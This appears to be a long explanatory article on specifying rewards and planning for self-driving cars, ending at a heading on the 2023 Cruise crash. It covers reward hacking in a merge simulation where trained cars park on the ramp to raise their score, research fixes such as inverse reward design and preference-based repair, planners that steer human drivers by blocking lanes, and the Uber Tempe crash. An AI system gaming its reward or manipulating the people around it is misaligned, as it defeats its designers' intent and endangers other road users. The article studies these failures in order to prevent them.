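More capable software makes only some flawed rewards more dangerous. Longer training helped CaRL, whose best possible score still requires completing the trip without infractions. In the merge, the policy scores higher by blocking the ramp, so better optimisation makes traffic worse. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards across traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, and the true score dropped in five. One of the four traffic rewards gave too little weight to harsh acceleration but did no harm.

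This result comes from a 2022 simulation with small networks, and the reward is unusual for a car. It counts every vehicle equally, so the policy can hold up the car's own passengers to benefit the majority. A robotaxi rewarded for its own progress would earn nothing by parking on a ramp. The result is more relevant to an operator that manages a whole fleet, or to a city that pays for smoother traffic.

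Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could spot the bad policies without access to the true score. Their three detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted network with a single hidden layer of four units. Anyone watching the simulation would have noticed the parked cars at once, but the detectors were less reliable. On this merge, the best detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 71% of the time. The other two did so 53% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

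### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the written reward unchanged and penalise the policy for departing from human-like driving:

training score = return on the written reward − *λ* × √*χ*²

The term *χ*² measures how differently two policies divide their time among combinations of situation and action. It rises steeply when the trained cars spend time in situations that human-like driving almost never reaches, such as sitting on a ramp for minutes. The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty and should be larger when the written reward correlates more weakly with the true one.

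The best version brought the true score to −1.15, about half as negative as the score for human-like driving and close to the −0.93 achieved by training on the true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by comparing true scores. Liu and colleagues object that a designer who doesn't know the true reward could not do this. The method also needs a reference policy that already drives reasonably well, since the penalty keeps the car's driving close to that policy.

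### Reading a written reward as evidence

Another approach is to infer the true reward from the one engineers wrote. Engineers tune a reward until the car drives well in a set of test scenes, so the finished reward is strong evidence of what they want in those scenes but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced an inference method based on this observation.

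The conference abstract of *Inverse Reward Design* gives a driving example. A designer thinks about clean roads and writes a reward that works on them, but the same reward makes the car drive too fast on snowy roads.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training scenes, as judged by the true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

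Here *V* is the average true return, in the training scenes, of a car that optimises the written reward. The number *β* expresses how competent the designer is. At zero, the written reward carries no information, and the higher *β* is, the more closely the method trusts it. Bayes' rule then reverses the formula:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(*β* × *V*) / *Z*

P(true reward) is how plausible each candidate seemed beforehand. *Z* adds up exp(*β* × *V*) over every reward the designer could have written, which stops a candidate from looking likely just because it scores every drive highly. Calculating *Z* exactly is impractical because each possible written reward requires planning a new set of drives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of rewards or treat the written reward as if it were a set of recorded drives, from which inverse reinforcement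 learning can infer a reward.

On clean roads, an attribute for speed on snow is always zero, so a candidate that penalises speed on snow and one that ignores snow give identical values for *V* and *Z*. If the two were equally plausible at the start, they remain so, and the car has reason to be uncertain which is right when it first meets snow.

The car still has to choose a speed. Suppose that, compared with slowing down, keeping up speed on snow is worth +40 points under one candidate reward and −30 under the other. The average is +5, so a car that maximised the average would keep up its speed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of candidates and choose the path whose lowest score under any of them is highest. Keeping up speed has a lowest score of −30, and slowing down scores 0 under both candidates, so the car slows down.

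Inverse reward design was tested on a simulated robot in a grid of squares called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design largely avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or the target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. For inverse reward design, the inference was harder because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to account for routes planned on the classifier's labels.

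The assumption can fail in the highway merge. An engineer might reward average speed, watch a small network merge politely and approve the result. If a stronger optimiser then calculates *V* for the same scene, it will find that blocking the ramp scores best under the written reward, and the method will treat this as evidence that the engineer wanted the ramp blocked. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that inverse reward design needs a written reward that produces near-optimal behaviour, and that the standard reward-hacking tests, including this merge, don't meet that condition.

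### Choosing the next test scene

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better than avoiding everything unfamiliar. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) builds such questions into the development process. Its simulated car has to move to the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway, past two human-driven cars and two traffic cones. The car's reward is a weighted sum of six attributes: how far it is from its target speed, how hard it steers and accelerates, how far it is from the target lane, how close it comes to other cars, how close it comes to cones, and whether it leaves the road.

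The designer begins by writing weights that work in one scene. The software keeps 500 sets of weights that could be the true ones, given what the designer has written so far. It then draws 64 new scenes at random and works out how the car would drive in each scene under each set. If all the sets lead to the same path, the designer's answer will reveal nothing new. If they lead to different paths, the answer will rule many of them out. For each scene, the software estimates

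information gain = present uncertainty about the weights − expected uncertainty after the designer answers

and shows the designer the scene with the highest value. The designer writes weights that work there too, and the process repeats. Choosing each scene took about four minutes of computing.

He and Dragan measured the result as regret, the reward a car loses by using the inferred weights instead of the true ones. They scaled it so that 0 meant the best possible drive in a scene and 1 the worst. Calculating regret requires the true weights, so they first used a simulated designer. They tested the car in 500 scenes from a separate set. Choosing scenes by information gain produced lower regret than choosing them at random or picking the most crowded ones, and the differences were significant (p < 0.05).

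The crowded scenes tended to be repetitive, and earlier revisions had probably fixed most of the problems in them. One of the more useful scenes was a road with only two other cars, where the current weights caused a crash.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards for the same task. There was no known true reward to compare against, so He and Dragan counted faults such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Scenes chosen by information gain again gave the best result. Several of the drives the experts rated worst had none of these faults. In some, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which would pass a test that counts only collisions.

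If a scene shows that an attribute is missing, the designer can add it, and the software recalculates its estimates from all the rewards written so far. But the designer has to notice that something is missing, and the software can only propose scenes that its generator can produce. If the generator places only two cars and two cones, the designer will never see a scene with a school bus.

### Correcting a reward by comparing drives

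Writing new weights for every scene takes expertise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people only to say which of two drives is better. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

The correction is a neural network that takes in the situation, the action and what happens next. At first it is zero everywhere. Each round then has four steps:

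1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record drives by this policy and by a reference policy, for example one that imitates a few human drives.
3. Pair each drive by the trained policy with drives by the reference policy, and ask which one in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers collected so far.

When the written reward ranks a pair of drives wrongly, the correction could raise the better drive's score or lower the worse one's. The method favours lowering the worse score, because written rewards often go wrong by giving too many points to something undesirable. It also discourages changes where the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. In the merge, people would prefer the reference cars that join the highway to the trained cars that park on the ramp. The correction would therefore take points away from parking there and leave most of the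 reward alone.

The merge is one of the method's four main test environments, along with pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. For the merge, the researchers recorded 19 drives by each policy in every round, which made 361 pairs. They used a program instead of people to judge the pairs. It generated its answers from the true reward, with some random errors.

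The repaired reward produced better driving than the reference policy, and after the first round of comparisons no rival method did significantly better. But the merge was the only environment where the repair method never beat all its rivals by a statistically significant margin. After the first two updates, a method that learned a reward from scratch did equally well, so starting from average speed seems to have saved few comparisons here. The repair method's results were steadier from round to round, however.

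The repaired merge reward also kept working when the researchers trained new policies on it for longer, but policies trained on the repaired insulin reward eventually got worse, presumably because they exploited errors in it that the comparisons had not exposed.

Repair can also stop too early. Once the new policy beats the reference policy, the answers may agree with the repaired reward even if a much better way of driving exists, and the method then makes no further changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this. They also show that the method fails in the tomato world if it starts from a random reward, so the written reward must contain some useful information.

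Human judges would be slower and perhaps less reliable than the program. A person would have to compare hundreds of pairs of complete drives, with up to ten self-driving cars in each. In the tomato world, doubling the randomness in the program's answers made the results worse. With that much randomness, the program would be right only 75% of the time on a pair it had previously judged correctly 90% of the time.

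### Missing attributes and worst cases

Inverse reward design, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it, searches among weighted sums of given attributes. If those attributes include average speed, acceleration and headway but not commute time, no choice of weights will reproduce the true reward for the merge. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates.

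In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested two versions of a training method. The general version trains a policy against the worst of all the rewards that correlate with the written one to a chosen degree. The second is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of known attributes. When they evaluated the policies with attributes from the true reward, including ones missing from training, the general version lost little, but the second lost some of its advantage. Preference-Based Reward Repair depends less on a list of attributes because its correction is a neural network, but that network can only use information that the simulation supplies.

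A wider set of candidate rewards is more likely to include the true one, but its worst case is also worse. Liu and colleagues warn that too broad a set can make a policy overly cautious. Their general method, much like that of Laidlaw and colleagues, penalises departures from the reference policy. The size of the penalty depends on the assumed correlation. At 0.3, the value they selected for the merge, the penalty counts about three times as much as the written reward, and at 0.9 it counts about half as much as the written reward. There is no established way to choose the correlation when the true reward is unknown.

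Nothing limits how bad the worst-case reward can be in situations the reference policy never enters, so a car trained this way would tend to avoid anything its reference drivers never did. That would include parking on a ramp, but it could also include swerving onto an empty hard shoulder to prevent a crash.

The ramp and school bus from the earlier example show how this caution can affect driving. Suppose the car is given only a range for the weight *w* on each missing second of gap, from 3 to 40. On the ramp, the penalty for merging is then between 4.5 and 60, and the penalty for waiting is 6. At the bus, the penalty for passing is between 4.5 and 60, and the penalty for waiting is 45. A car that plans for the worst case assumes a penalty of 60 for both merging and passing, so it waits both times. This is correct at the bus, where there are children, but it also keeps the car sitting on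 the ramp, as the cars rewarded for average speed did.

The result changes if some of the candidate rewards also account for the danger to drivers coming up behind. If one of them subtracts 80 points for standing still on the ramp, the worst-case penalty for waiting rises to 86 points and the car merges.

Worst-case planning has to compare each path with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In Lavaland they got better results by using the robot's typical behaviour in training as the baseline. For a car, that would mean driving much as it did on the roads its designers had tested.

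## Merging and crossing when other drivers react to the car

In the worst-case example, the car stayed on the ramp because it was planning under uncertainty about which reward its designers wanted. Even when the reward is known, a car can get stuck there if its planner doesn't account for other drivers making room. The same reward can produce timid or pushy driving, depending on how the planner models the people around the car.

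### How a planner freezes

The simplest approach treats other cars as moving obstacles. The planner forecasts where each one will go and looks for a path that stays clear of them all, but forecasts become less certain further ahead. For example, two highway cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a 1.5-second gap between them are 37.5 metres apart. If either driver might speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second squared (an invented limit), each car could be 2 metres ahead of or behind its expected position after two seconds, and 18 metres after six. A planner that allows for the front car slowing and the rear car speeding up can then count on only 1.5 metres between them, which is too short for any car. Every similar gap in the traffic shrinks in the same way, so the planner finds no safe path and the car waits.

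*Unfreezing the Robot* (Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem in robots that move through crowds of pedestrians. Once a crowd is complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts would not solve the problem, because uncertainty has little to do with it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) argues that even a robot that knew everybody's exact path could freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. The same holds on the highway. Suppose a perfect forecast shows that a gap will be 15 metres long if nobody reacts to the car on the ramp. That is too short to merge into at speed, so the car waits for a longer gap, which may never come in dense traffic. A human driver would indicate and edge across, and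 the driver behind would slow down and widen the gap. A forecast that leaves out the effect of the car's own move cannot include that wider gap.

Trautman's doctoral thesis concludes that a planner of this kind will always freeze if the crowd is dense enough. People get through dense crowds by adjusting their paths to each other. In one cafeteria example, the robot took a wide detour while the people around it walked between one another. The thesis notes that if everyone planned as the robot did, they would all try to walk along the wall.

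His alternative predicts everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's, so that each path adjusts to the others. The robot then follows the path predicted for it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this over 488 runs with a real robot in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. With about one person per square metre, the best version of this cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, failed once the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre.

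The planner without cooperation was both less efficient and more dangerous, because its evasive moves took the robot to places where nobody expected it. A cafeteria robot moves slowly and has no lanes or right of way, so the numbers don't apply to roads, but merging into dense traffic has the same structure. This kind of freezing is a failure of prediction rather than specification, because it can happen with a sensible objective, such as getting across without hitting anyone, when the planner's predictions leave out how people respond.

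### Planning around the other driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built the response into the planner. They modelled the human driver as someone who also maximises a reward, and estimated that reward from examples of human driving. The planner then solves one optimisation inside another:

human's response to a plan = the action that maximises *R*(human), given the car's plan

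car's plan = the plan that maximises *R*(car), given the human's response to it

To score a candidate plan, the software first predicts how the human driver would respond to it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later summary of this research, describes this as a leader–follower game in which the car moves first and the human responds. The human in the model never tries to influence the car in return.

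With the earlier cost function, predicting another driver's reaction can change the car's choice even when the weights stay the same. That function added seconds of delay to *w* times the number of seconds by which the gap falls short of 3. Suppose *w* is 3 and the car is on a ramp, with one driver approaching and open road behind her. Merging behind her adds 6 seconds of delay. If the planner predicts that she will hold her speed, merging ahead leaves a gap of half a second, for a penalty of 7.5, so the car merges behind. If it predicts that she will brake until the gap is 1.5 seconds, the penalty for merging ahead falls to 4.5, so the car merges ahead. In a simulation by Sadigh and colleagues, the car likewise merges behind when it treats the human driver as a moving obstacle and ahead when it anticipates her braking.

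In other tests, the simulated car blocked two lanes so that the human driver would move to a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first. The researchers had rewarded the car for getting the human across first but had not programmed reversing as a signal. The optimiser found that reversing worked, presumably because the extra room made crossing more attractive to the modelled driver.

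Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study, which suggested that the car could get real people to react as it had planned. The group's tests with people were small, however. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, describe one in which eight participants drove in a simulator with a top-down view of the road, either attentively or while distracted. The group systematically analyzed only coarse outcomes, such as whether the human yielded, which could show that the car was able to influence drivers but not whether they minded.

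The method also depends on an accurate model of the human driver. If the approaching driver is looking at her phone and doesn't brake, the car will have cut into a half-second gap. That would be a more serious prediction failure than freezing.

### A passive planner tries to leave the highway

*MPCFormer* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network trained on recorded highway traffic to predict how up to six surrounding vehicles will respond to each motion the car considers. The planner chooses among these motions using a weighted objective, and separate hard limits keep the car a minimum distance from other vehicles.

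Hu and colleagues compared it with a passive planner built from two standard traffic formulas, one for following and one for changing lanes. The simulated car had to make three lane changes in a short stretch of US Highway 101 to reach its exit. There were six settings, combining three levels of congestion with normal or aggressive traffic, and 100 random tests in each. These are the averages:

| Planner | Took the exit | Missed it | Collided |
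|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 39.3% | 43.0% | 17.7% |
| Learned by reinforcement | 71.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| MPCFormer | 94.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The passive planner's collisions are more surprising than its missed exits, and they show that a passive planner isn't necessarily a safe one. Yet in three of the six settings, two of them the more congested ones with aggressive traffic, it kept the longest average headway of the three planners in the runs without a collision. An engineer who used headway to measure caution would have preferred it in those settings, even though it crashed in 16 to 23% of those tests.

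The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling other drivers' reactions, because the planners also differ in their rules, cost functions and safety limits. The surrounding drivers were simulated with formulas, so the result depends on how closely those formulas match the way real drivers make room for a merging car.

MPCFormer's cost function has six terms, covering the car's position along the road, speed, acceleration, distance from the target lane, heading and steering. Hu and colleagues set the weights by hand, from experience, giving 100 to distance from the target lane, 50 to steering and 10 to each of the others. None of the terms measures how the manoeuvre affects other road users, and the evaluation doesn't include how hard other vehicles had to brake.

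### What the other drivers thought of it

Most drivers would accept some moves that rely on somebody else slowing down. People often change lanes this way, nudging towards the next lane until a gap opens. It is harder to defend a car that blocks two lanes to make another driver move into a third. Reversing at a crossing may seem polite to the driver in front, but it would alarm a cyclist waiting behind.

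In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car tries to learn how fast the human behind it wants to travel. If the human seems to want a high speed, with 23 metres per second as the example threshold, the car slows down beside a wide gap in the next lane to block the human, who then moves over. The manoeuvre is meant to help the faster driver, who on a real road could easily mistake it for deliberate obstruction. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which uses similar planning to arrange traffic more efficiently, acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. To keep the calculation manageable, each car considers its influence on only one human and treats everyone else's actions as fixed.

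Scarì and colleagues asked people what it was like to drive against Sadigh and colleagues' controller. They adapted the controller to a realistic vehicle and put it in a driving simulator with a highway merge. Twenty drivers took part in pairs, wearing virtual reality headsets. Each drove ten practice merges and then forty more, half against the automated car and half against the other participant. The researchers told the drivers that the other participant would always be driving the other car.

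The automated car did reasonably well by the usual measures. The order in which the two cars merged was much the same as between humans, although the difference was statistically significant when the participant was on the ramp. The automated car was involved in 11 collisions in 400 trials, compared with 3 in 400 trials between humans. Scarì and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions, that is weak evidence that the car was as safe as a person.

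The drivers' experience differed more clearly. They spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, which the researchers took as a sign of extra mental effort. At the end of the merge they felt safe less often and unsafe more often. Thirteen of the twenty drivers noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, though they hadn't been told that two of the colours marked automated cars. One called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless", and another couldn't tell whether the car was going to accelerate or stop.

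Not all of the complaints are evidence of a problem with the objective. Jerky speed changes may come from the controller's simplified model of people, or from the weights, which the researchers had to retune for their simulator. The headset view also had no mirrors, and most participants were students and researchers at one Dutch university. Still, the study found a problem for other drivers that a count of successful merges would not have shown.

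It also found that people adapt to automated cars. Of the thirteen who noticed a difference, seven became more cautious and five took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead. A planner designed to predict that the other driver will brake would be wrong about the second group, and its own behaviour would be part of the reason they drive that way.

### Charging the car for inconvenience

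When Sadigh and colleagues' planner evaluates a merge, it calculates how the other driver's own reward changes. It uses this result to predict whether she will brake, but doesn't include it in the car's objective. If two plans end with the same gap and delay, they therefore score the same, even if one lets her lift off the accelerator and the other makes her brake hard. This is a specification failure because perfect prediction wouldn't change those scores.

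Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, saw a general pattern in this. As long as planners merely kept out of people's way, a selfish cost function did little harm. Once planners could predict reactions, the same selfishness led them to cut people off and to inch forward at junctions to go first. Sun and colleagues therefore added the human's inconvenience to the car's cost:

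cost = car's own cost + *λ* × courtesy term

courtesy term = max(0, human's cost − human's cost in an alternative world)

The alternative world is the best that the human could reasonably have hoped for, and *λ* is the weight on the human falling short of it. The car gets no bonus for making the human better off than that. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account in which people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The choice is also practical, because if the term counted all of the human's inconvenience, the car would be penalized for delays it didn't cause and might become too conservative.

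In tests of the term on a simulated road at one-tenth scale, a car with a low *λ* merged close in front of a human driver, who had to brake. As *λ* rose, the car left a bigger gap, and when the human was travelling slightly faster, the car merged behind. When turning left across oncoming traffic, the selfish car went at once, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the junction.

The human's "best hope" turned out to matter as much as the weight. In one scene, a human wants to turn right onto a road where the automated car is approaching from the left. Sun and colleagues tried three alternative worlds:

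- The automated car isn't there, so the human turns at once.
- The automated car exists only to help, so it slows down and the human again turns at once.
- The automated car carries on as before, so the human has to wait.

With either of the first two versions, the courteous car slowed down and let the human go. With the third, it went first because the human was no worse off than in the alternative world. The courtesy term was therefore zero, and no value of *λ* could have changed the outcome. The third version happens to match the usual rule that traffic on the main road has priority. But it would also give no penalty to a car that was already driving too fast, since anyone who waited for it would have had to wait in the alternative world too.

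A very high weight on courtesy also produced odd behaviour. In another scene, the automated car had to use the oncoming lane to get past an obstruction. A human driver was approaching in that lane, and another vehicle was waiting behind the automated car. The automated car reversed to block the waiting vehicle until the human had passed. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver. Sun and colleagues concede that this manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads, and that how to be courteous to many people at once remains an unsolved problem.

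Their evidence that people drive courteously comes from 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of these, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used each to plan the other 53. The one with the courtesy term produced paths much closer to those people actually drove. Because these 53 lane changes weren't used in the fitting, the closer match wasn't just a result of having an extra parameter to adjust.

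However, fitting *λ* to human driving doesn't settle what it should be for a self-driving car. Sun and colleagues call the trade-off "difficult to set" and note that we may not want a car to optimise what human drivers do. They suggest that a car with no passengers could be more courteous than a human driver, in which case *λ* would depend on whether anyone is in the car.

In traffic, it depends on them too. If a single driver is approaching the ramp and braking for the car costs her the equivalent of one second, merging ahead now costs 4.5 + *λ*, and merging behind still costs 6. With open road behind her, most people would expect the car to wait, which requires *λ* to be above 1.5.

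Suppose the car is in a slow queue where two lanes become one and drivers take turns. If the car goes, the next driver loses four seconds, and the penalty is 4*λ*. If it lets her go, the car loses four seconds, and the penalty is 4. The car therefore takes its turn only if *λ* is below 1. With the value that was right on the ramp, it lets her through, then faces the same choice with each driver behind her. Sun and colleagues' simulated planner looked only one second ahead, and a planner with that horizon would never add up the car's repeated delays. The car would freeze again, this time because *λ* is too high for the queue.

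### Selfishness as an angle

Psychologists had a measure for this balance long before there were self-driving cars to apply it to. Social value orientation describes how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of on-ramp merging, traces the version used in driving to a ring-shaped diagram by Griesinger and colleagues, on which each person's preference is an angle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the formula:

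total utility = cos *φ* × own utility + sin *φ* × other person's utility

At 0° only the person's own utility counts, and at 90° only the other person's does. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) calls these angles egoistic and altruistic. It calls 45°, where the two utilities count equally, prosocial.

Schwarting and colleagues brought the idea into a game-theoretic model of driving in 2019. In their model, the angle can describe the car's own objective, and the car can also estimate each human driver's angle to improve its predictions. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) reports that a model explained and reproduced human driving better once it included social preferences. That is a reason to use the angle for prediction, but it doesn't show which angle the car itself should have.

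Dividing the formula by cos *φ* leaves the car's own utility plus tan *φ* times the other person's, so the angle sets a courtesy weight. The main difference is that Sun and colleagues count only the harm beyond what would have happened in the alternative world. In the last example, the car needs an angle above about 56° to wait on the ramp and below 45° to take its turn in the queue, so no single angle produces both behaviors.

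*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines the two ideas. It weights a courtesy term by sin *φ* and restricts the angle to between 0° and 45°, so the car never counts the human's inconvenience for more than its own cost. Such a car would behave correctly in the queue at any angle below 45°, and would cut in on the ramp at every permitted angle. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) finds that the best angle for traffic as a whole lies somewhere between the two extremes. This is easy to believe, since a car at 90° would give no weight to its own passengers' journey.

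The formula also treats the car's interests as separate from everyone else's. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* objects that both sides share some benefits, above all avoiding a collision. If a designer includes the same collision penalty in both utilities, turning the angle from 0° to 45° doubles the penalty's weight relative to the car's own delay, so a change meant to make the car kinder also makes it more cautious. The same study concludes that no measure of social preference yet works across different scenes.

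Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making*, object to inferring altruism or egoism from driving data. How people drive depends heavily on how urgent their trip is, so someone racing to a hospital would look like an egoist. They propose instead counting how often a driver violates other people's right of way.

This is easier to observe than a driver's motives, and it would penalize a car for cutting in even if everyone brakes in time. But it requires agreement on who should go first, which at a merge depends partly on local custom. Scarì and colleagues note that German drivers customarily let others join the highway, while drivers in some other countries are less likely to.

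## Two crashes with published engineering findings: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Companies rarely publish their cars' objectives, but after two crashes investigators published details of how the software had chosen its actions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. In each case a rule that made sense in ordinary traffic increased the danger to the person in the road.

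### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of tracking

Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental software approached at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software recorded. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

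| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
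| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors first detected the woman from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. That mistake alone need not have been fatal, since planning mainly requires detecting that something is moving across the road. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not determine that she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

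Correct classification would have solved only part of the problem. The software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their movement, but only if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians. Uber knew that people crossed in such places. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised pedestrian dummies.

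### One second without braking

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. A situation also counted as an emergency if the deceleration would have to build up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software followed these steps:

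1. It held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time, but the car gave her no alert.
2. If the hazard was still there, it calculated whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision.
3. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually.

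In Tempe, the one-second pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the software began the gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that isn't there and brakes violently. This was a reasonable worry. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a later braking defect lists rear-end crashes as the risk. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The count doesn't show how many of the 25 followed a needless stop.

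In ordinary traffic, "few hard stops" is a good proxy for careful driving, because a driver who looks well ahead seldom has to brake hard. The proxy fails when somebody is in the road and the careful response is to brake hard. Suppose a designer considers hitting a pedestrian 10,000 times as bad as one needless hard stop. Braking at once is then worthwhile as long as more than about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Uber's pause lasted one second whatever was ahead, and a car at 43 mph covers 19 metres in that time. Such a delay is easier to justify if somebody else will brake in the meantime, and Uber relied on the operator to do that.

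The third step has a different flaw. It treats all collisions as equally bad, like the rewards that give a scrape at walking pace the same penalty as a fatal impact. If braking cannot prevent the crash, the rule assigns no value to braking hard, even though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 40.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would still have hit the woman at a little over 30 mph if it had braked as hard as it was allowed to from 1.2 seconds before impact, because braking could build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change and no pause, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

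The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software had recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of the variations, because slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But in a separate track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

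Uber later removed the pause and let the car brake hard even when this would only soften an impact. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence of how often the software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

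### How much of Tempe was the objective?

With perfect perception and prediction, the car would have recognized 5.6 seconds before impact that a pedestrian was crossing the road. It could have slowed gently, and the emergency rules would never have applied. Uber's simulation of the crash with its September 2018 software supports this. The newer software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. By the specification test, Tempe was mainly a failure of perception and prediction.

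The rule against softening an unavoidable impact is a specification failure. Even with perfect sensors, a car following it would hit harder than necessary if, for example, a child ran out from between parked cars too late for the car to stop. In Tempe, the rule made a difference only after the other failures had produced an emergency.

The one-second pause is harder to classify. Perfect perception would produce no false alarms, so the car would have no reason to pause. Uber had compensated for unreliable perception by changing how the car braked. The specification test assumes perception works, so it can't determine how a car should act when its designers know perception often fails.

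A cautious driver slows down when they can't tell what is in the road ahead. Uber's car slowed by about 1 mph in the seconds before the emergency, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The NTSB gives the thresholds for emergency braking but not the penalties that the planner used in normal driving, so outsiders can't tell whether an object that kept changing classification affected those penalties.

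The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept her phone. The investigators estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber had designed its braking rules around an alert operator, but it did little to make sure there was one. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had made the job harder by cutting the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Its managers also rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars.

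### San Francisco: a stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

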